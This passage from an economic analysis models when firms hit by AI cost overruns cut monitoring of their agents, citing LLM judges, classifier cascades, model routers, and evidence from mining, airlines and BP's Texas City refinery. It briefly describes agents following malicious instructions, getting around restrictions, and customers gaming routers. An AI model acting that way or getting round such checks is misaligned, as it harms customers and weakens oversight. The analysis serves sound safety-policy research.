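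The loss share also affects how many tasks a firm should take on. Shavell (2005), in *Liability for Accidents*, separates how often someone does something risky, z, from how much they spend on care each time, x. If b(z) is the benefit, p(x) the chance of an accident and h the harm, society gains

b(z) − z × (x + p(x) × h)

Someone who pays for all the harm maximizes this, but someone who pays for less of it chooses too much activity, too little care or both. Suppose the run cost rises to $2.60 and the loss share is 20 percent. Without the monitor, a task costs the company $2.70, including 10 cents of harm, so it keeps running the agent. But the full cost is $3.10, which is more than the task is worth. With the monitor, the full cost would be $2.95 and the task would be worth doing.

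### Different harms, different loss shares

Most firms pay for some harms and not others. Suppose that 30 of the 50 cents come from mistaken payments, which the company bears in full, and 20 cents come from disclosing passport details, for which it pays only a tenth, so its overall loss share is 64 percent. Suppose also that the monitor consists of two checks that cost 10 cents each, and that each check stops 70 percent of its own kind of harm. The payment check saves the company 21 cents. The privacy check prevents 14 cents of harm but saves the company only 1.4 cents.

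Under either kind of budget, the company does best by keeping the payment check and dropping the privacy check. With the fixed budget, it can then run about 57,100 tasks. Harm from mistaken payments falls from the planned $9,000 to $5,100, while harm from disclosures rises from $6,000 to $11,400. Total harm is only 10 percent above the plan, but customers bear much more of it.

Companies' reports to investors suggest that loss shares do vary this way. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, matched 1,901 AI incidents with the risks that the companies responsible had disclosed in US securities filings. These filings must cover risks that matter to investors, so they should mention a harm to outsiders only if it could cost the company money. The companies had disclosed the relevant type of risk for 67 percent of system failures, such as errors and security breaches,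 but for only 2 percent of harms to society at large, such as damage to news media or democratic processes. The difference between the two kinds of harm is very large, but it is weak evidence about the size of any loss share, because almost half of the valid matches relied on a general sentence about the company's AI.

### Why a moderate overrun is worse for the monitor

Under a fixed budget, the monitor is most at risk when costs rise a little. Let v be the value of a task, c the run cost, m the price of the monitor, and h₀ and h₁ the harm per task without and with it. If the budget is too small for all the tasks even without the monitor, or only just large enough, keeping the monitor pays when the loss share is above

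(m × v) ÷ (c × (h₀ − h₁) + m × h₀)

The table applies this to the travel company. In the first row, the budget covers every task, so the flexible-budget threshold applies.

| Run cost | Tasks with the monitor | Tasks without it | Loss share needed to keep it |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.00 | 100,000 | 100,000 | 57% |
| $1.20 | 85,700 | 100,000 | 115% |
| $1.50 | 70,600 | 80,000 | 96% |
| $2.00 | 54,500 | 60,000 | 75% |
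| $2.50 | 44,400 | 48,000 | 62% |

At $1.20, even a company that paid for all the harm would drop the monitor, because keeping it would displace 14,300 tasks that would each earn $1.80 before subtracting harm. At $2.50, keeping it displaces only 3,600 tasks that would each earn 50 cents. The company gives up less by monitoring as the margin shrinks, which is the opportunity-cost effect from the mining model.

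Most agent overruns in the earlier surveys were moderate, so the model predicts that many of those firms would be tempted to cut monitoring if they had fixed budgets and wide margins. However, a firm that is only slightly over budget may find the extra money more easily, in which case the 57 percent threshold applies.

### When the monitor's price doubles

So far, the monitor's cost has stayed at 20 cents. It could rise too, depending on what raised the agent's bill. Longer runs give the monitor more text to process, and a supplier's price increase affects both the agent and the monitor if they use the same supplier. Charges from a data platform might not affect the monitor.

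Suppose the monitor's price doubles to 40 cents while the run cost is $2. Under the fixed budget, the company can run 50,000 tasks with the monitor, causing $7,500 of harm, or 60,000 without it, causing $30,000. But it would now keep the monitor only if its loss share were at least 114 percent under a flexible budget or 133 percent under a fixed one. A company that paid for exactly the harm it caused would be right to drop the monitor, because it would be spending 40 cents to prevent 35 cents of harm. The most such a company should pay for the monitor is 35 cents under the flexible budget and 28 cents under the fixed one. Under the fixed budget, a price increase of just over 40 percent would therefore make it drop the monitor.

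The company's best response is to look for a cheaper check. *StepShield* (2026) tests a cascade in which fixed text patterns settle 74 percent of an agent's steps and an LLM judge examines the rest. The cascade's cost saving hardly changed when the share of misbehaving agents rose from 1 to 20 percent. If the same share of steps went to the judge here, the 40-cent monitor would cost about 10 cents. If the cascade prevented as much harm as the original monitor, it would be worth its cost at loss shares above 29 percent under the flexible budget and 41 percent under the fixed one. If it prevented only half as much, the thresholds would be 59 and 77 percent, almost the same as for the original monitor. But the company would then have $18,500 of expected harm under the fixed budget, more than twice the $8,200 with the original monitor.

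A firm could also make smaller savings. Pramod and colleagues had each of their locally run LLM monitors score a transcript five times and averaged the results. A firm with a similar monitor could ask for fewer scores, but would lose some reliability.

The supplier may also absorb the price. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has an auto mode in which a classifier, rather than the user, checks the agent's actions. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), in August the company stopped charging customers on several plans for the classifier's tokens. For those customers, m is zero and a cost surprise gives them no reason to turn the classifier off. Anthropic now bears the cost and has to decide how much checking to pay for.

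Monitoring only some of the runs doesn't help the travel company. With a run cost of $2, each check costs the same and prevents the same amount of harm, so it should monitor either all runs or none. Partial coverage makes sense when errors spread, for example because one wrong booking record misleads later runs. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) offers a conceptual model of this case. If r is the cost of reviewing an action, h the expected harm from an unreviewed one and β the strength with which errors spread, the best share of actions to leave unreviewed is

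(r − h) ÷ (2 × β × h)

With r = 20 cents, h = 6 cents and β = 1.5, the formula gives 78 percent, so the firm should review 22 percent of actions. If the cost of a review rises by 20 percent, to 24 cents, the formula gives 100 percent and the firm should review nothing.

### Testing the assumptions

The travel company knows its harm rates exactly, but real firms do not. If harm is half as large as the manager thinks, every threshold doubles, and the monitor isn't worth 20 cents even to a company that pays for all the harm. If harm is twice as large, the flexible threshold falls from 57 to 29 percent. Even a large developer has little data on harm rates. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that the classifier missed 17 percent of just 52 dangerous actions from real sessions, so the true miss rate could plausibly be between 9 and 30 percent. The sample also doesn't show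 how often such actions occur.

A monitor also helps a company find out how much harm its agent does, a benefit the model leaves out. Suppose the loss share is 50 percent and the harm without the monitor is equally likely to be 20 or 80 cents a task. A monitor that stops 70 percent of the harm would then save the company either 7 or 28 cents a task. The average saving is 17.5 cents, less than the monitor's price of 20 cents, so under a flexible budget a one-month trial would lose $2,500 on average. But if the trial revealed the true rate of harm, the company could keep the monitor only in the bad case, where it gains $8,000 a month. That is worth $4,000 a month on average, so the trial would pay for itself within a month of ending.

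The model also assumes that one person weighs profit against harm. CIO Dive reports that in an IBM survey of 2,000 technology executives, two thirds of chief information and technology officers said they were accountable for AI systems they did not fully control. Suppose the travel company's loss share is 80 percent, but three quarters of its losses come out of the legal department's budget. The manager who pays for the monitor bears a loss share of only 20 percent and drops it, even though the company would be better off keeping it. A safety department that controlled the monitor but had no responsibility for sales might keep it even if it cost more than it was worth.

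Responsibility is also divided between the deployer and its vendor. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance*, model a deployer that monitors to gather evidence against its vendor. The more harm the deployer is exposed to, the more it monitors. But if switching vendors is expensive, the evidence is less useful, because the deployer can't credibly threaten to leave. In their example, raising the switching cost from 1 to 9 reduces monitoring from 0.10 to 0.03 on the model's scale. The vendor then does less to prevent harm, and the chance of harm rises from 27 to 37 percent. An expensive integration could therefore weaken monitoring both by using up cash and by tying the deployer to its vendor.

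The travel company's loss share leaves out damage to its reputation, although κ in the mining model includes bad publicity. If a firm loses customers after an incident, its losses can exceed the harm itself, which puts its loss share above 100 percent. At 150 percent, the travel company would keep the monitor even at 40 cents. But customers can only react to incidents they hear about. Allmendinger and colleagues found that the companies responsible reported fewer than 2 percent of the incidents themselves, so publicity depends mostly on victims, journalists and researchers.

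A firm close to bankruptcy doesn't fit a constant loss share either. Beard (1990), in *Bankruptcy and Care Choice*, showed that such a firm may take too little care or too much when care costs money. Suppose a start-up with $1 million faces a 40 percent chance of causing $10 million of harm, of which it can pay at most a tenth. A $200,000 monitor that halves the chance would leave the start-up $40,000 better off on average. The lower risk saves it 20 percent of $1 million, which equals the monitor's price, but if the accident still happens, the $200,000 would have gone to the victims anyway. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) describes this as a subsidy for care, but it also cites strong evidence from environmental liability that firms unable to pay for harm tend to be less careful.

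Finally, some safety work makes an agent more useful. If the travel company's monitor also corrects mistakes that would annoy customers, adding 10 cents to the value of each task, the thresholds fall from 57 to 29 percent and from 75 to 50 percent. If it adds 30 cents, the monitor pays for itself under either budget, even if the company bears none of the harm.

Auto mode may be a real example of this. In Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 paid testers, the testers caught 13.6 percent of dangerous commands and the classifier caught 89 percent. Business customers who used auto mode also completed about 25 percent more sets of code changes. Anthropic sells the product, and more productive teams may have adopted it first, so the classifier may not have caused the whole increase. But it does remove the delay of waiting for human approval, which gives a firm short of money a good reason to keep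 a check like it. The experiment is also a reason to be careful with the mining analogy. Testers caught about 17 percent of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts, so asking staff for more approvals may add very little safety.

### Predictions for different firms

The table lists what the adapted model predicts after a cost surprise, if other things are equal.

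| Firm | Predicted response |
|---|---|
| Has a flexible budget, and its tasks are still profitable | Keeps its runs and its monitoring unchanged |
| Has a fixed budget and pays for a middling share of the harm | Runs fewer tasks and drops the monitor |
| Has a fixed budget, a moderate overrun and a wide margin | Is most tempted to drop the monitor |
| Earns a thin margin on each task | Withdraws the agent from some tasks, which reduces exposure |
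| Has little cash after a one-time integration overrun | Keeps its runs but buys less safety |
| Uses monitors that run on the same models as its agents | Cuts more checks than a firm that relies on access limits and rules in code |
| Uses agents that could harm both the firm and outsiders | Keeps the checks that protect the firm and drops those that protect outsiders |
| Can't easily leave its vendor | Monitors less |

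The clearest test would compare firms with increased token bills to firms with one-time integration overruns of the same size. If tight cash is the main influence, both groups should cut their monitoring by similar amounts. If the opportunity cost of safety matters more, the firms with increased token bills should run their agents less and keep more of their testing and staff approval. Researchers would also need to know whether each firm's monitors had become more expensive, or they could mistake the effect of that increase for the effect of tight cash.

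## Safety under financial pressure in mining, airlines and manufacturing

The model predicts that a higher token bill and a one-time integration overrun will affect safety differently. No one seems to have tested this prediction on AI agents, but economists have made similar comparisons in factories, mines and airlines, where accidents are much easier to count than an agent's mistakes.

### Debt, cash and injuries

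In *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, Cohn and Wardlaw (2016) matched the injury records of 25,380 US workplaces with the accounts of the 2,251 companies that owned them. The data run from 2002 to 2009. The average workplace had 353 employees and about four injuries a year per 100 employees.

When a company's debt increased by 22 percent of its assets (one standard deviation), its workplaces had 5.6 percent more injuries the following year. For a workplace of average size, that is slightly less than one extra injury a year. Injuries that kept someone off work rose by 6.5 percent. In industries that rely heavily on buildings and machinery, total injuries rose by 7.7 percent. These effects are modest, but larger than earlier estimates of how much injury rates change when a workplace is fined after a safety inspection or its workers unionize.

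Cohn and Wardlaw found no pattern of higher debt after bad years for injuries. Such a pattern would be expected if injuries were causing the debt by running up costs. Companies with more cash also had fewer injuries, but this link disappeared when Cohn and Wardlaw compared each workplace only with itself in other years. Companies with plenty of cash may simply be better run. The link between debt and injuries remained in the same comparison, though Cohn and Wardlaw caution that it isn't strong evidence of cause and effect.

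Cohn and Wardlaw then studied three events that changed how much cash some companies had, for reasons unrelated to safety. In 2004, a US law let companies bring foreign profits home at a tax rate of 5.25 percent instead of 35 percent. In 2007 and 2008, credit markets froze, which hurt companies that happened to have a lot of debt falling due. Between 2002 and 2009, swings in the oil price changed how much cash oil producers could pass to their other businesses. In each case, they compared affected workplaces with similar unaffected ones.

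| Event | Affected workplaces | Estimated effect on injuries | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax holiday, 2004 | Owned by companies with foreign profits | 8.7% fewer | Not significant in one of two models when matched within industries |
| Credit crisis, 2007–2008 | Owned by companies with much debt due within a year | 11.9% more | The two groups already had different injury trends |
| Rising oil price, 2002–2009 | Non-oil workplaces owned by oil producers | 8.4% fewer | Only 150 workplaces at 19 companies |

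The percentages are for a very large change in annual cash flow, equal to 14.6 percent of a company's assets. The tax holiday and the credit crisis each changed cash by only about 4 percent of assets, and the measured drop in injuries after the tax holiday was about 2.4 percent. The 11.9 percent for the credit crisis may be too high, since the coefficient printed in the paper works out to about 9 percent.

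None of the three comparisons would be convincing alone. But they have different weaknesses and mostly involve different companies, so another explanation would require the same pattern to appear three times by coincidence. The evidence is weaker for serious injuries, where only five of ten estimates were statistically significant.

### Why safety is an early target

Money spent on safety pays off slowly, through less downtime, fewer lawsuits and lower wages, because workers accept less pay for safer jobs. Serious accidents are also rare, so a manager can't easily show investors what the money bought. Cohn and Wardlaw argue that a company short of cash may therefore reject safety spending even when it would more than pay for itself. The safety specialists they interviewed repeatedly named budgets as an obstacle.

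Companies don't generally track what they spend on safety, because much of it is staff time. A factory that shuts down a faulty machine until someone repairs it loses production, but no invoice records this as a safety cost. A retailer whose engineers spend a week testing an agent before a launch has no invoice for that safety cost either.

Cutting safety appears to be expensive for the company itself. When a company's injury rate was one standard deviation higher, its market value the next year was lower by about 6 percent of its assets. Cohn and Wardlaw estimate the cost at roughly $99,000 per injury, although they advise taking this figure "with a grain of salt". The link may not be causal, since bad management could cause both injuries and a low market value. But if the estimate is roughly right, a company that saves $50,000 on maintenance and has one more injury as a result loses money.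 A shortage of cash would explain why a company makes such cuts anyway.

Some studies have found the opposite. Filer and Golbe (2003), for example, found that companies with more debt had fewer violations of safety rules. Cohn and Wardlaw note that Filer and Golbe used a small sample and didn't compare each workplace with itself over time. The 2003 study also counted violations instead of injuries, and a company short of money might cut only the safety work that inspectors don't check. A company using AI agents could likewise keep the written policies and approval forms that auditors ask to see, but spend less time reviewing what its agents did.

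Cohn, Nestoriak and Wardlaw (2021) found that workplaces became safer after private equity buyouts, which usually add a lot of debt. This finding is harder to dismiss because two of the three researchers also wrote the study linking debt to injuries. A buyout also brings new owners and often new managers, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of debt, but it does suggest that better management can outweigh the pressure of debt.

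### Why injuries rise in good times

A separate group of studies, using data on whole economies, has found that workplace injury rates rise in economic booms. If companies become less safe when they are short of money, injury rates should fall in booms instead. Charles and colleagues, whose mining model the previous section adapted to agents, set out to explain this contradiction.

The study combined quarterly prices for 16 metals from 1983 to 2015 with the safety records of about 2,500 US mines, more than two thirds of them gold mines. Because a single mine has almost no influence on the world price of its metal, a price change works like an experiment in which some mines suddenly earn more for the same work.

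After a 1 percent price rise, a mine's employees worked 0.33 percent more total hours the next quarter. Injuries per full-time worker rose by 0.15 percent, and routine inspections found 0.13 percent more violations. Violations involving serious negligence by the mine's operator also rose, although the paper gives inconsistent figures for the size of the increase. If the effect works equally in both directions, a 20 percent price fall would reduce injuries per full-time worker by about 3 percent.

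New and inexperienced workers account for only part of the increase, since injuries also rose among people who had been at the mine for more than six months. Severe injuries, which are hard to hide, rose as well, so the increase is probably not just workers reporting injuries more freely in good times, when they are less afraid of losing their jobs.

Charles and colleagues separated the effect of cash from the effect of price by looking at companies that owned mines producing different metals. Suppose a company owns a gold mine and a silver mine. If the price of silver rises, the company can spend some of the extra money on the gold mine, but an hour of digging for gold is worth no more than before. A 1 percent rise in the average price of the metals from a company's other mines reduced a mine's injury rate by 0.021 percent. The price of a randomly chosen metal that the company didn't produce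 had no effect.

This mostly resolves the contradiction. Cohn and Wardlaw chose events that gave companies more or less cash without changing the value of what an affected factory made. A boom raises both cash and the value of output, and in metal mines the temptation to produce more outweighed the benefit of extra cash. The effect of a mine's own price was more than five times as large as that of its sister mines' prices. The two effects aren't directly comparable, though, because a head office may pass on only part of the extra cash from the sister mines.

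Data from mines without sister mines give some further support. These mines depend on sales of their own metal for cash, so a rise in its price should relieve any cash shortage more than at mines in larger groups. Their injury rate rose by 0.07 percent for each 1 percent rise in price, compared with 0.16 percent at those mines, although the difference was borderline significant.

If agents are like mines, a higher cost per run should make each run slightly safer, because the weaker incentive to rush matters more than the loss of cash. A one-time integration overrun should make runs slightly less safe, because it reduces cash without weakening the incentive to rush. The first prediction is less certain, since whatever raises token costs may also make monitoring more expensive.

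### Airlines and narrowly missed targets

Airlines are a closer match for agents in one respect, because their accidents harm customers as well as employees. *Profitability and Product Quality* (Rose, 1990) studied 35 large US airlines from 1957 to 1986 and found that less profitable airlines had more accidents and other safety incidents, especially among the smaller airlines. Cohn and Wardlaw report that Dionne and colleagues (1997) also found more accidents at airlines with low operating margins, and some evidence that debt mattered, but only at airlines whose debts exceeded their assets.

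Phillips and Sertsios (2011) found in *How Do Firm Financial Conditions Affect Product Quality and Pricing?* that airlines in financial distress also provided worse ordinary service, such as mishandling more bags and arriving late more often. Service improved once an airline entered bankruptcy, possibly because bankruptcy protection gives it relief from creditors while it reorganizes. If so, a company's quality could suffer more while it is trying to avoid bankruptcy than during bankruptcy.

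BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines profitability and their accident rates* describes a later study by Madsen of 133 US airlines from 1990 to 2007. The study found that accidents were most likely when an airline's profits were close to its target. The chance of an accident fell by 7 percent for every 10 percent that profits were above or below the target. This doesn't necessarily contradict Rose, who measured how profitable airlines were rather than how close they came to a target, since an airline with low profits can still be meeting its target.

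Charles and colleagues report that Caskey and Ozel (2017) found a similar pattern among publicly traded companies. Those that just barely met investors' earnings forecasts had higher injury rates than those that missed them or beat them comfortably. A manager who is one cent per share short of a forecast can close the gap by postponing maintenance or speeding up production. If she is 50 cents short, these measures won't be enough, so she has less reason to try them. Both studies fit the earlier argument that safety work is most at risk after a moderate overrun.

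### The Texas City explosion

On March 23, 2005, workers at BP's oil refinery in Texas City, Texas, restarted a distillation tower after maintenance. They pumped flammable liquid into it for more than three hours without letting any out. The gauge wrongly showed the level falling, and a high-level alarm failed to sound. When the tower overfilled, the liquid escaped through a stack that opened into the air instead of leading to a flare, which would have burned it off safely. The vapor caught fire, probably when an idling truck backfired. The explosion killed 15 people, all in or near temporary office trailers. It injured another 180 and cost more than $1.5 billion.

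The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's official investigation, *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007), traces the accident partly to years of cost-cutting by BP and by Amoco, the refinery's owner until the two companies merged. The 25 percent budget cuts it mentions for 1999 and 2005 were targets. The 1999 target applied to running costs, and Texas City came close to meeting it, with a cut of 23 percent in one year. The 2005 target applied to capital spending. The refinery's manager protested and got less than half of the money back, which left a cut of more than 12.5 percent.

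The earlier cuts reduced the refinery's fixed costs by 52 percent between 1992 and 1999, and its maintenance spending by 41 percent over roughly the same period. Between 1998 and 2004, BP cut the training budget for its sites in the area from $2.8 million to $1.4 million and the training staff from 28 to eight. The operators who overfilled the tower had never practiced for such an emergency on a simulator. The head of training later said the main objections to simulators had been their cost and the staff needed to keep them up to date.

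BP also passed up chances to replace the stack. In 2002, engineers designing a flare for another part of the refinery asked whether to make its pipe large enough to serve this unit too. Managers chose a smaller pipe, which would save $150,000. Connecting the unit would have cost more than that, but the smaller pipe ruled out a convenient way to do it.

One project at the refinery closely resembles a cost surprise. In 2002, BP began a program to reduce pollution from stacks like this one, and its estimated cost rose from $6 million to $89 million. Managers then narrowed the program to what the company needed to comply with a limit on benzene waste and canceled the work planned for this unit. That work would not have prevented the explosion, because the relief valves would still have emptied into the same stack. The team had considered connecting the stack to a flare but rejected the idea because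 budget cuts had delayed a necessary safety study.

BP rejected this account of the accident, and a company spokesman quoted in EHS Today's *CSB* pointed out that BP's own investigation had not identified budget decisions as a root cause. Some of the failures had little to do with money. BP put the trailers near the unit mainly for convenience, and the operators didn't follow the startup procedure. An investigation that starts from an explosion also can't show how many refineries made similar cuts without one. But the link to spending doesn't rest only on hindsight, because in 2002 an internal BP review had already blamed the refinery's poor condition on a decade of reduced maintenance.

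BP could easily have afforded the repairs. Texas City made more than $1 billion in profit in 2004, the most of any BP refinery, and executives asked for the second 25 percent cut late that year. The refinery was short of money because head office limited its budget. Studies that measure whether a whole company is short of money will miss cases like this.

Managers also took false comfort from the refinery's injury rate. It was a third of the industry average before the explosion, and it was the only safety measure that counted toward staff bonuses in 2003 and 2004. But leaks and other accidental releases rose from 399 in 2002 to 607 in 2004. Executives considered stepping in but decided against it because the injury rate had improved. Falls and cuts are common and mostly minor, and a site can get better at preventing them while the risk of an explosion grows. A retailer could make the same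 mistake by judging its agent by the share of complaints it resolves, which can rise even as the agent becomes more likely to disclose a customer's address.

### How far the comparison with agents goes

For most companies, an agent overrun is very small compared with the changes in cash that Cohn and Wardlaw studied. The average overrun estimated earlier from IDC's survey was about $19,000 a month, or $228,000 a year, which is 0.2 percent of assets for a company with $100 million in assets. If checks on agents responded to cash as injuries do, the effect would be less than 0.2 percent, too small to notice. But a start-up with $2 million in assets that went $60,000 a month over budget would lose 36 percent of its assets in a year. By the same calculation, its failures would rise by roughly 20 to 30 percent, although this goes well beyond the range of the data.

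The research on company finances is therefore most relevant to small firms whose main business is running agents. In a large company, the pressure is more likely to come from a department's budget, as it did at Texas City. A manager at the retailer has to find $60,000 a month within her own department, even if the company has millions in the bank.

Injuries are also much better recorded than agent failures. US employers in the national injury survey must log every injury that needs more than first aid, even if they cut their safety budgets. Records of agent failures often come from the safety work itself. In the earlier refund example, halving the review work raises expected harm by a third, but reviewers catch and record only 20 errors a month instead of 40. A researcher who relied on the retailer's records would conclude that the cut had made the agent safer.

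Workplace accidents harm workers, who can demand higher pay for dangerous jobs, while agents can harm customers, who can't demand a discount for a risk they don't know about. In the earlier model, a firm that pays for little of the harm its agents cause never buys checks on them, so it has none to cut when money is short. Such a firm's agents could be less safe than its factories at all times, yet their safety could fall less under financial pressure.

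Finally, agent safety can change much faster than workplace safety. The link between debt and injuries lasted for at least two years, probably because machines wear out gradually and workers who miss training stay untrained. The retailer can switch off an LLM judge in a minute, leaving every later conversation unchecked. It can also switch the judge back on the same day, whereas Texas City's managers expected repairs to the refinery's neglected infrastructure to take years. A brief budget crisis might therefore do less lasting damage to agent safety than to refinery safety, as long as the company keeps the people who know how to run the checks. Annual data like those used for injuries could easily miss a six-week gap in monitoring.

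## How companies changed their agents when costs rose

Companies that tried to cut their AI bills in 2026 mostly delayed or shrank agent projects, moved work to cheaper models, or limited what employees could spend. Surveys and news reports describe these changes in some detail but rarely mention whether testing or monitoring changed too. Judging their effect on safety therefore mostly means working out how each change affects exposure and safety work per run.

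### Smaller and slower rollouts

Four surveys from spring 2026 asked whether costs had changed companies' plans, and the results seem to conflict. EY's *C-Suites Pivot from AI Adoption to Unlocking Value* (2026) reports that more than twice as many companies were expanding their AI rollouts as reducing them. KPMG's *Global AI Pulse Q2 2026* (2026) reports that nearly half had delayed or scaled back agents because of cost. *AI Bill Shock Hits the Boardroom* (2026), a press release from the cost-management company Mavvrik, reports that a quarter had delayed or scaled back AI projects of any kind for the same reason. In McKinsey's annual survey, *The state of AI in 2026*, Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues (2026) found that operating costs had constrained AI use at a fifth of companies.

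| Survey | Who answered | What it asked | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| EY | 534 senior leaders in the US | Had token costs made the company reconsider the scope or pace of its AI rollout? | Scope: 37% expanding, 15% reducing. Pace: 29% faster, 15% slower |
| KPMG | 2,145 senior leaders in 20 countries and territories | Had the company questioned, delayed or scaled back agents because costs began to outweigh value? | 24% scaled back, 25% delayed, 22% only questioned, 24% did none of these |
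| Mavvrik | 396 enterprises | What did unexpected AI costs lead to in the past year? | 40% went to the board, 33% froze spending, 25% delayed or cancelled a project |
| Tinkoff and colleagues | 1,719 people, from executives to junior staff | Had operating costs constrained the company's use of AI? | 20% yes |

Mavvrik's press release gives its figures as shares of all the organizations surveyed. CFO Dive applies them only to the 62 percent that said an unexpected AI cost had materially changed a business decision, which would reduce the 25 percent to about 16 percent of the full sample. The release is probably more reliable, since it comes from Mavvrik and refers to "40% of organizations". But its headline claim that one company in four cancelled a program is overstated, because the 25 percent includes companies that only delayed one.

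The surveys conflict less than they seem to, because KPMG counted any company that had delayed or scaled back even one agent. Suppose every company has ten agents, and each agent has an independent 6.5 percent chance of being delayed or scaled back because of cost. About 49 percent of companies would then delay or scale back at least one agent, even though more than nine in ten agents would go ahead as planned. EY asked about the direction of the whole rollout, so a company that paused one agent and launched five could belong to both KPMG's 49 percent and EY's 37 percent.

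McKinsey's figure is lower partly because a company can drop an agent that isn't worth its cost without thinking of its AI use as constrained. Junior staff may also not know about projects that managers cancelled. When Tinkoff and colleagues asked about agents specifically, about one respondent in ten reported a constraint. In technology, 25 percent of respondents reported some constraint on AI, compared with 12 percent in consumer goods and retail.

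Most companies that go over budget may simply pay the extra cost. McKinsey's *Burning through the AI budget* repeats the finding that 93 percent of companies exceed their AI budgets. If that figure and the 20 percent that limited their use of AI applied to the same companies, at least 73 percent would have gone over budget without limiting use. In the earlier model, a firm with a flexible budget and profitable tasks also pays the extra cost, and its monitoring does not change.

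Exposure is probably still growing. According to Tinkoff and colleagues, the share of organizations using agents at scale rose from 27 to 40 percent in a year among those with at least $1 billion in revenue, but stayed at 22 percent among smaller ones. The careful-deployment hypothesis, however, is about what firms would have done without the cost surprise. KPMG's survey is the most useful of the four on this question because its respondents named cost as the reason for the delay. It supports the claim that cost surprises reduce exposure below what companies had planned. EY's 37 percent is harder to interpret, because a company might extend a tool to more departments to justify its cost, or it might have expanded anyway.

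The agents that companies drop over cost aren't necessarily the dangerous ones. An agent fails a cost review when it is expensive compared with the labor it replaces, which is most likely where that labor is cheap, as in customer service. Companies would therefore tend to drop agents that answer customers' questions and keep agents that help with medical decisions or change important software.

A spending freeze can be worse for safety than a cancelled project because it typically stops new contracts and hiring but leaves existing agents running. Suppose the retailer freezes hiring just as its refund requests grow from 10,000 to 12,000 a month. Its reviewers can still check only 5,000, so coverage falls from 50 to 42 percent and expected harm rises from $6,000 to $8,000, even though nobody has cut the safety budget.

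Companies that sell AI products can also raise their prices. In Mavvrik's survey, 49 percent of organizations had repriced AI-powered products because of unforeseen costs. This response is relatively safe because it brings in money without changing the safety checks, and higher prices may also reduce the number of runs.

Other companies save money by having coding agents write software they would otherwise have bought. Tinkoff and colleagues found that 32 percent had decided against buying at least one product or feature for this reason. EY connects the trend to cost pressure. In its survey, 72 percent of leaders said problems with such software were slowing their progress. About a third named security risks as a barrier, and a similar share named regulatory compliance. Building software this way adds to exposure because coding agents do more work. The company also has to do the testing and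 security work that a vendor would have done.

### Switching to a cheaper model

On June 24, 2026, the US bank Citi switched off its employees' access to Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. 404 Media's *Companies Are Throttling Employees’ AI Use Because It’s Too Expensive* reported this from leaked messages, which Nolan (2026) summarizes in *Major Companies Throttle Employee AI Access as Costs Exceed Budgets*. The bank's billing had changed that month from a flat subscription to usage-based pricing, and in an internal email it called the three models "the primary driver of elevated enterprise consumption". Citi had already asked employees to choose weaker models unless they needed a strong one. It recommended GPT-5.3-Codex for simple questions and writing code, and stronger models such as Claude Sonnet 4.6 for decisions about how to structure software.

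*Microsoft reports are exposing AI's real cost problem* (Angelo, 2026) describes reports that Microsoft was cancelling most of its Claude Code licences and moving engineers to GitHub's Copilot. The financial company Revolut replaced Claude with models it runs itself, according to *We were highly skeptical about the cost of AI* (Hale, 2026). AT&T kept several models and used a router, a program that sends easy requests to cheap models and hard ones to expensive models. *AT&T Slashes AI Costs by Adopting Model Routers and Open Source* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports savings of up to 56 percent for coding and some other tasks. Many companies waste money by using Claude Opus even to write emails, according to a complaint in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

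Switching to a cheaper model doesn't reduce exposure. Employees can run as many agents as before, and may run more because each run costs less. The error rate changes, and the company no longer knows what it is. Its earlier tests measured how the old model behaved with the company's instructions, tools and guardrails. The new model may respond differently to the same instructions, choose different tools or take more steps. The company can still use the 500 test complaints to test the new agent, but the old results are very weak evidence of how it will behave.

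Some of the other checks also depend on the model. A probe won't work on another model without retraining. An LLM judge may raise many more false alarms, or miss more errors, because the new agent writes differently. Human reviewers have learned which mistakes to expect from the old model. Access limits in ordinary code, such as a $200 refund ceiling, are unaffected. A company that switches models without testing again has therefore reduced its safety work per run, even if it spends as much on safety as before.

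A smaller model may be more or less safe as an agent than a larger one. It might follow a malicious instruction that a larger model would recognize, or lose track of a rule during a long run. But it might also be less able to find a way around a restriction. Model size also had mixed effects on how well the monitors described earlier worked. A company has to test the model in its own system, because the model's size and its score on a public benchmark aren't enough to determine how safe it will be there.

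Even good tests detect increases in common failures more reliably than in rare ones. Suppose the retailer's old model mishandles 1 percent of complaints and the cheaper one mishandles 2 percent. In 500 tests, the old model would fail about five times and the cheaper one about ten, so the manager has a fair chance of noticing. But if address leaks rise from one in 10,000 conversations to five in 10,000, 500 tests of the cheaper model have only a 22 percent chance of producing a leak. To detect that increase, she would need tests designed to provoke leaks, or a check on every conversation in which the agent opens an address record.

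Testing again is cheap compared with the savings. If the new model halves the cost of a conversation to 60 cents, the retailer saves $60,000 a month. Running the 500 complaints eight times would cost $2,400 and two weeks of an engineer's time another $7,500, together about five days of savings. Keeping the old model during those two weeks would cost another $28,000 in lost savings. Because the delay costs nearly three times as much as the testing, a manager under pressure is more likely to skip the tests to avoid the delay than to avoid the expense. As a compromise, she could give the new model 5 percent of the refunds at first and have staff check each one. The 500 checks a month would cost $1,000.

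Routers need separate testing because a hard request may look easy. Suppose the retailer's large model gets 1 percent of refunds wrong, and a small model gets 1 percent of easy refunds wrong but 5 percent of hard ones. The router sends 7,000 of the 10,000 monthly refunds to the small model, including 500 hard ones by mistake. The large model then makes 30 errors, and the small model makes 65 on the easy refunds and 25 on the hard ones. The total is 120 errors, compared with 100 if the large model handled every refund, and expected harm rises from $6,000 to $7,200. Testing the small model only on easy refunds would not reveal this increase. A dishonest customer could also word a request so that it looks simple and goes to the small model.

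A company that runs its model in-house, as Revolut does, can train probes, which it couldn't do with a rented model. It also decides when to upgrade, so a supplier can't force it to test again. But it loses any checks that its former supplier ran, such as the classifiers that block requests for help with weapons, and has to build replacements or go without. More companies will face this choice, since PYMNTS's *Tech Giants Ration Premium AI as Company Budgets Hold* (2026) reports that companies are moving work to cheaper open models.

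### Spending limits

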